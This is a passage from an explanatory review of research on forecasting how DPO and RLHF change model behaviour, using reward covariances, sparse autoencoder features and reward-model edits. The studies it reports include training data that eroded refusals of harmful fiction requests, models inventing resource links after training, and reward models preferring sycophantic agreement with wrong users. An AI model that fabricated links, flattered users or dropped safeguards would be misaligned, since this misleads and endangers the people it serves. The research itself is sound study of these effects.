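The approximation becomes poor for large bonuses and eventually gives impossible values. It also gives zero for a feature that never appears in the samples, because such a feature has no covariance with anything.

The same rule also predicts side effects. If replies with lists average 300 words and the others average 200, the bonus of 0.05 should make the average reply about 8 words longer, even though the bonus doesn't depend on length. Training raises the probability of whole replies, including every feature that comes with the rewarded one. A correlation can therefore correctly predict what training does even if it would mislead an investigator about what caused a score.

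The covariance has to be calculated within each prompt and then averaged across prompts. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to all replies to coding questions, and those replies often contain lists. Pooling the prompts would then give a positive covariance between lists and reward, even if replies with lists score no better than other replies to the same question. Training can't change which questions users ask, so the model learns nothing about lists from this covariance.

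The average gap in f between chosen and rejected responses estimates the same quantity. In the usual model of preferences, reply A beats reply B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), which is about ½ + (r_A − r_B)/4 when the scores are close. The gap is then about the average of ½(r_A − r_B)(f_A − f_B). If both replies are independent samples from the model being trained, this average equals the within-prompt covariance of f and r. DPO uses no separate reward model but has the same theoretical optimum, so the gap is a reasonable forecast for it too. But the responses in preference datasets often come from other models, which violates the sampling assumption.

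The rule also means a forecast shouldn't control for length. If a reward favours long replies, and replies with lists tend to be long, training will produce more lists even if annotators are indifferent to them at any given length.

### What does Goodfire's R² of 0.9 measure?

Goodfire says in its June 2026 post, *Predictive Data Debugging*, that it can predict which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken, with an R² of 0.9 between its predictions and what the model learns. The underlying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), describes the method and tests in full.

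The researchers studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B before DPO. They took features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations and grouped those that tend to be active together into clusters. For each cluster, they compared how often its features were active in chosen and rejected responses. They then ran DPO, sampled replies to Dolci prompts from the model before and after training, and measured how much each cluster's activity had changed.

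R² is the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another explains. Here each data point is a cluster of features, so an R² of 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95) means that clusters more common in chosen responses also tended to increase more after training. This is strong evidence that the gap contains useful information, but it comes from one dataset, with test prompts from the same source. It also doesn't mean that the method can predict 90% of a model's behaviours.

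A few clusters with large changes can also dominate R². Bhalla and colleagues note that a feature may appear more in chosen responses only because those responses are longer. A general increase in length could therefore raise both the predicted and actual values for many clusters, which would improve the fit even if the method could not predict each cluster separately.

A more specific forecast, of how responses to one cluster of similar prompts will change, had an R² of only 0.58. Many of these clusters contained about 0.1% of the data. Such a small group may have little effect on the model, and other examples can outweigh it.

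Some Dolci pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests presented as fiction, so the researchers predicted that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards. It did, in models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so training had reduced refusal in general. Subtracting a score for the unwanted behaviour from the reward was the most consistent way to raise refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in accuracy.

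Another cluster contained requests for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, the model included more links in its replies to such requests, as forecast, and manual inspection showed that nearly all of them were invented. The best intervention, which changed the training on the suspected examples, reduced the number of links but didn't bring it back to the level before DPO.

A third prediction, about questionable fan fiction, had even weaker support. Filtering out matching pairs did not stop DPO from increasing this behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues found many more similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data, and suggest that other preference pairs may have strengthened an existing tendency. A feature can therefore predict a change even when the pairs that contain it are not the only cause.

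### Forecasting changes in values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 forum study from the MATS research programme, tests similar forecasts on values such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. The researchers ranked 265 values by how strongly a model's answers favoured them, before and after fine-tuning or DPO, using 43,960 questions that each put two values in competition.

To predict how DPO would change each value, they subtracted the representation of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, averaged the differences over the dataset, and projected the average onto a direction for that value. They compared representations from activations, gradients and text embeddings, and judged each by the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

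The correlations were mostly positive. Activations worked better for DPO, and text embeddings worked better for ordinary fine-tuning. On a dataset of buggy code, activations gave a moderate correlation, but embeddings failed because they only measure the meaning of text and the code doesn't resemble a discussion of values. Using 1% of a dataset gave similar forecasts to using all of it, which suggests that the signal was spread throughout the data.

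Many of these successes may come from predicting only whether the model will refuse more or less often. The answers that best expressed values such as respect for intellectual property were often refusals, so a general change in how often the model refused moved many values together. The researchers wrote a second test whose questions and model answers avoided refusals, and the values were still related, though less strongly. A correlation over 265 values is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the values changed independently.

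The clearest failed forecast was for HH-Harmless, a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. Its chosen responses are safer than its rejected ones, so the forecast was that training would make the model safer. But the chosen responses were still much less safe than what the model would have written itself, and training made it less safe. The covariance rule requires comparing each response with the model's own replies, and the gap between two responses from other models doesn't provide that comparison.

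The researchers also trained on 16,000 DPO pairs, once with the usual labels and once with the labels swapped. A forecast based only on the differences between responses would predict changes of equal size in opposite directions. Training on the swapped labels produced larger and more predictable changes, towards more refusal. The model had already learned to refuse in earlier training, and it was easier to strengthen that tendency than to reverse it. The researchers describe their overall results as "somewhat inconclusive".

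### Forecasting the effect of a reward-model edit

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test the covariance rule under more controlled conditions in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They knew exactly how the reward had changed, and they sampled replies from the model they were about to train, so their experiment meets the conditions that ordinary preference data often violate.

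They compared the rule with a forecast based on each feature's effect on the reward. This effect is the average fall in the reward model's score when someone deletes the feature from a reply and leaves the rest unchanged. The forecast multiplies the changes in these effects by the covariances between the features.

The researchers made eight edited copies of a reward model, each with a different combination of reward values for headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of outside resources. A ninth copy was a placebo, retrained in the same way but with the original values. They then trained six starting versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model against each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each. Before these runs, they sampled 16 replies to each of 200 prompts from every starting version, scored the replies with every reward model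 and finalised the forecasts.

The table shows results at the end of training. GRPO is a second reinforcement learning algorithm. A direction counts only if the forecast had the same sign for every starting model. The share explained refers to the size of the changes in headings and bold type, list markers, and length.

| Test | Correct directions, covariance rule | Share explained, covariance rule | Share explained, prices |
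|---|---|---|---|
| Planted edits | 20 of 20 | 82% | 50% |
| Planted edits with GRPO | 22 of 22 | 75% | 55% |
| Real replacement reward models | 7 of 7 | 77% | 30% |

Per-feature reward weights also predicted the direction of all 20 changes in the main test, so the covariance rule's advantage is in predicting their sizes. Most of that advantage comes from length, where the rule explained 84% of the change and the weights explained 7%. Retraining a reward model to favour headings can also raise its scores for the longer replies that contain them. The covariance rule includes this effect because it uses the whole change in score, while the weights leave it out.

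Deleting features one at a time can also misestimate their effect on reward. Removing headings and bold type lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. When one kind of formatting is removed, the other partly makes up for it, as backup components do in an ablation test.

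The researchers got the 82% by fitting one multiplier for each feature after seeing the results, so the formula alone didn't predict the sizes. The multipliers were between 41 and 49, while the theoretical value, 1/β, was 200, so the models moved about a quarter as far as the optimum would imply. The 77% for the real replacement reward models also relies on multipliers fitted afterwards. In a stronger test, with three replacements and three starting models, the researchers kept the multipliers from the planted edits and fixed the forecasts before training. The covariance rule still explained 66% of the changes.

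A smaller multiplier makes sense early in training. After one small step, a feature's average changes by roughly the learning rate times its covariance with the reward, whatever the value of β. Wang and colleagues varied β in 18 further runs and found that it barely affected the initial response, which later levelled off. Doubling β should have halved the final change, but reduced it by only about 27%.

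The method also failed on two of the eight edits, which led to runaway length, with 48% and 30% of replies reaching the maximum. The researchers excluded both under a rule fixed in advance, so the headline results cover six edits. A developer wouldn't know beforehand which edits to exclude, although both of these raised the reward for summaries and lowered the reward for headings.

The covariance rule's forecasts of quality did not stay accurate for as long as its forecasts of features. The researchers measured how far the reward model's score exceeded the average score from two stronger reward models, which stood in for true quality. The rule predicted how the six edits would rank by their effect on this excess. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking after 20 to 30 steps, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. The reversal also appeared with GRPO, but not with the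 real replacements.

The reason may be that training changes the covariance. Models trained with a reduced reward weight on headings moved furthest from their starting point. In a later experiment, the researchers recalculated the covariance after 400 steps and found that the incentive under the reduced weight had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another. They recommend recalculating it at a checkpoint, which requires only new samples and scores. All these results come from one small language model and one family of experiments, so the multipliers may not apply elsewhere.

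### Which correlated trait does the reward favour?

The covariance rule can forecast that lists and length will rise together, but it doesn't show which one the reward model favours, and a developer needs to know that to correct the model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separate length from correctness by changing one and keeping the other fixed. For each school mathematics problem, they generated an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or long.

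None of the five reward models passed. An older one preferred long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the bias towards length. A pooled correlation can hide such a penalty. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 between reward and length on a broad test set, but this may reflect the better quality of the longer answers in that set rather than a preference for length.

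Fein and colleagues then subtracted the average activations on concise correct answers from those on long ones, and removed the resulting direction from the reward model's activations. For general requests, they fitted a new direction on 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others, with 64 replies to each. The average size of the correlation between reward and length among replies to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For mathematics problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and choosing the highest-scoring reply gave the correct answer 62.8% of the time instead of 62.1%.

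Writing style is harder to isolate. The researchers calculated how probable each reply was under one language model and subtracted the median for a group of others. This removes the effect of text that is probable under every model, such as common phrases, so the difference measures how closely a reply resembles one model's style. The absolute correlation between this score and reward averaged about 0.1, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of language model and reward model.

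Unlike the length test, this comparison doesn't hold quality fixed. A reward model may score a certain language model's style highly in itself, or that style may be common in good answers. A better test would be to rewrite the same answer in different styles and check that its content had not changed.

Removing one direction didn't work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. Reducing this tendency also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues found that an intervention aimed at bold type often reduced emoji and tables as well. Using scores from sparse autoencoder features caused fewer of these side effects than using a direction fitted to each kind of formatting, but it removed less of the formatting.

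### Two trends can match without a connection

Once training has begun, a researcher can also look for features whose activation changes with the reward. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its checkpoints, so that a given feature represents the same direction throughout, whereas separate autoencoders would number their features arbitrarily. They then correlated each feature's average activation with the reward over 13 checkpoints and kept features with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8. A feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93.

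Any two series that rise steadily have a Spearman correlation of 1, whether or not one affects the other. The statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense-correlations" in 1926. An invented example shows how little they can reveal:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Feature activation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The reward and the feature both rise at every step, so their rank correlation is 1. But the reward rises by 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, while the feature rises by 1, 2, 1 and 2. The feature rises more when the reward rises less, so the correlation between their changes is −1. Training alters thousands of features at once, and any that drift steadily will correlate with the reward. Thirteen checkpoints from one run are also not independent observations, so an ordinary significance test would make the correlation look far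 more significant than it is.

The timing of the increase makes the correlations even harder to interpret. Du and colleagues report that about 86% of the increase in feature activity happens in the first 50 steps. They saved checkpoints every 50 steps, so most of the increase falls between the first two, and the ranks of the other 11 depend on much smaller changes.

Their other checks provide better evidence. Across four reinforcement learning algorithms, the changes in features had an average Spearman correlation of 0.42, so the pattern isn't unique to one run. They also took the features that had increased most and added their directions to the starting model's activations. The reward required a correct answer inside a special tag, so they measured tags and correctness separately.

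| | Starting model | With features added | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required tag | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Any answer in the required tag | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Correct answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

Adding random directions did not have the same effect, so the features can cause the change in formatting that earned most of the early reward. Correctness in any format rose much less, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that the features improved the model's reasoning. Removing a different set of features, linked to arithmetic, lowered the trained model's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing a set of formatting features, the kind that correlation with reward had mostly picked out, had almost no effect.

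The covariance rule could have predicted the increase in tags before training. Every rewarded answer from the starting model had a tag, so the covariance between the tag and the reward across all problems was 0.05 − 0.092 × 0.05, or about 0.045, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. Estimating the covariance within each prompt would require several answers to each problem. That estimate would compare answers from one model at one moment, so steady drift during training couldn't create a correlation, as it can between two trends.
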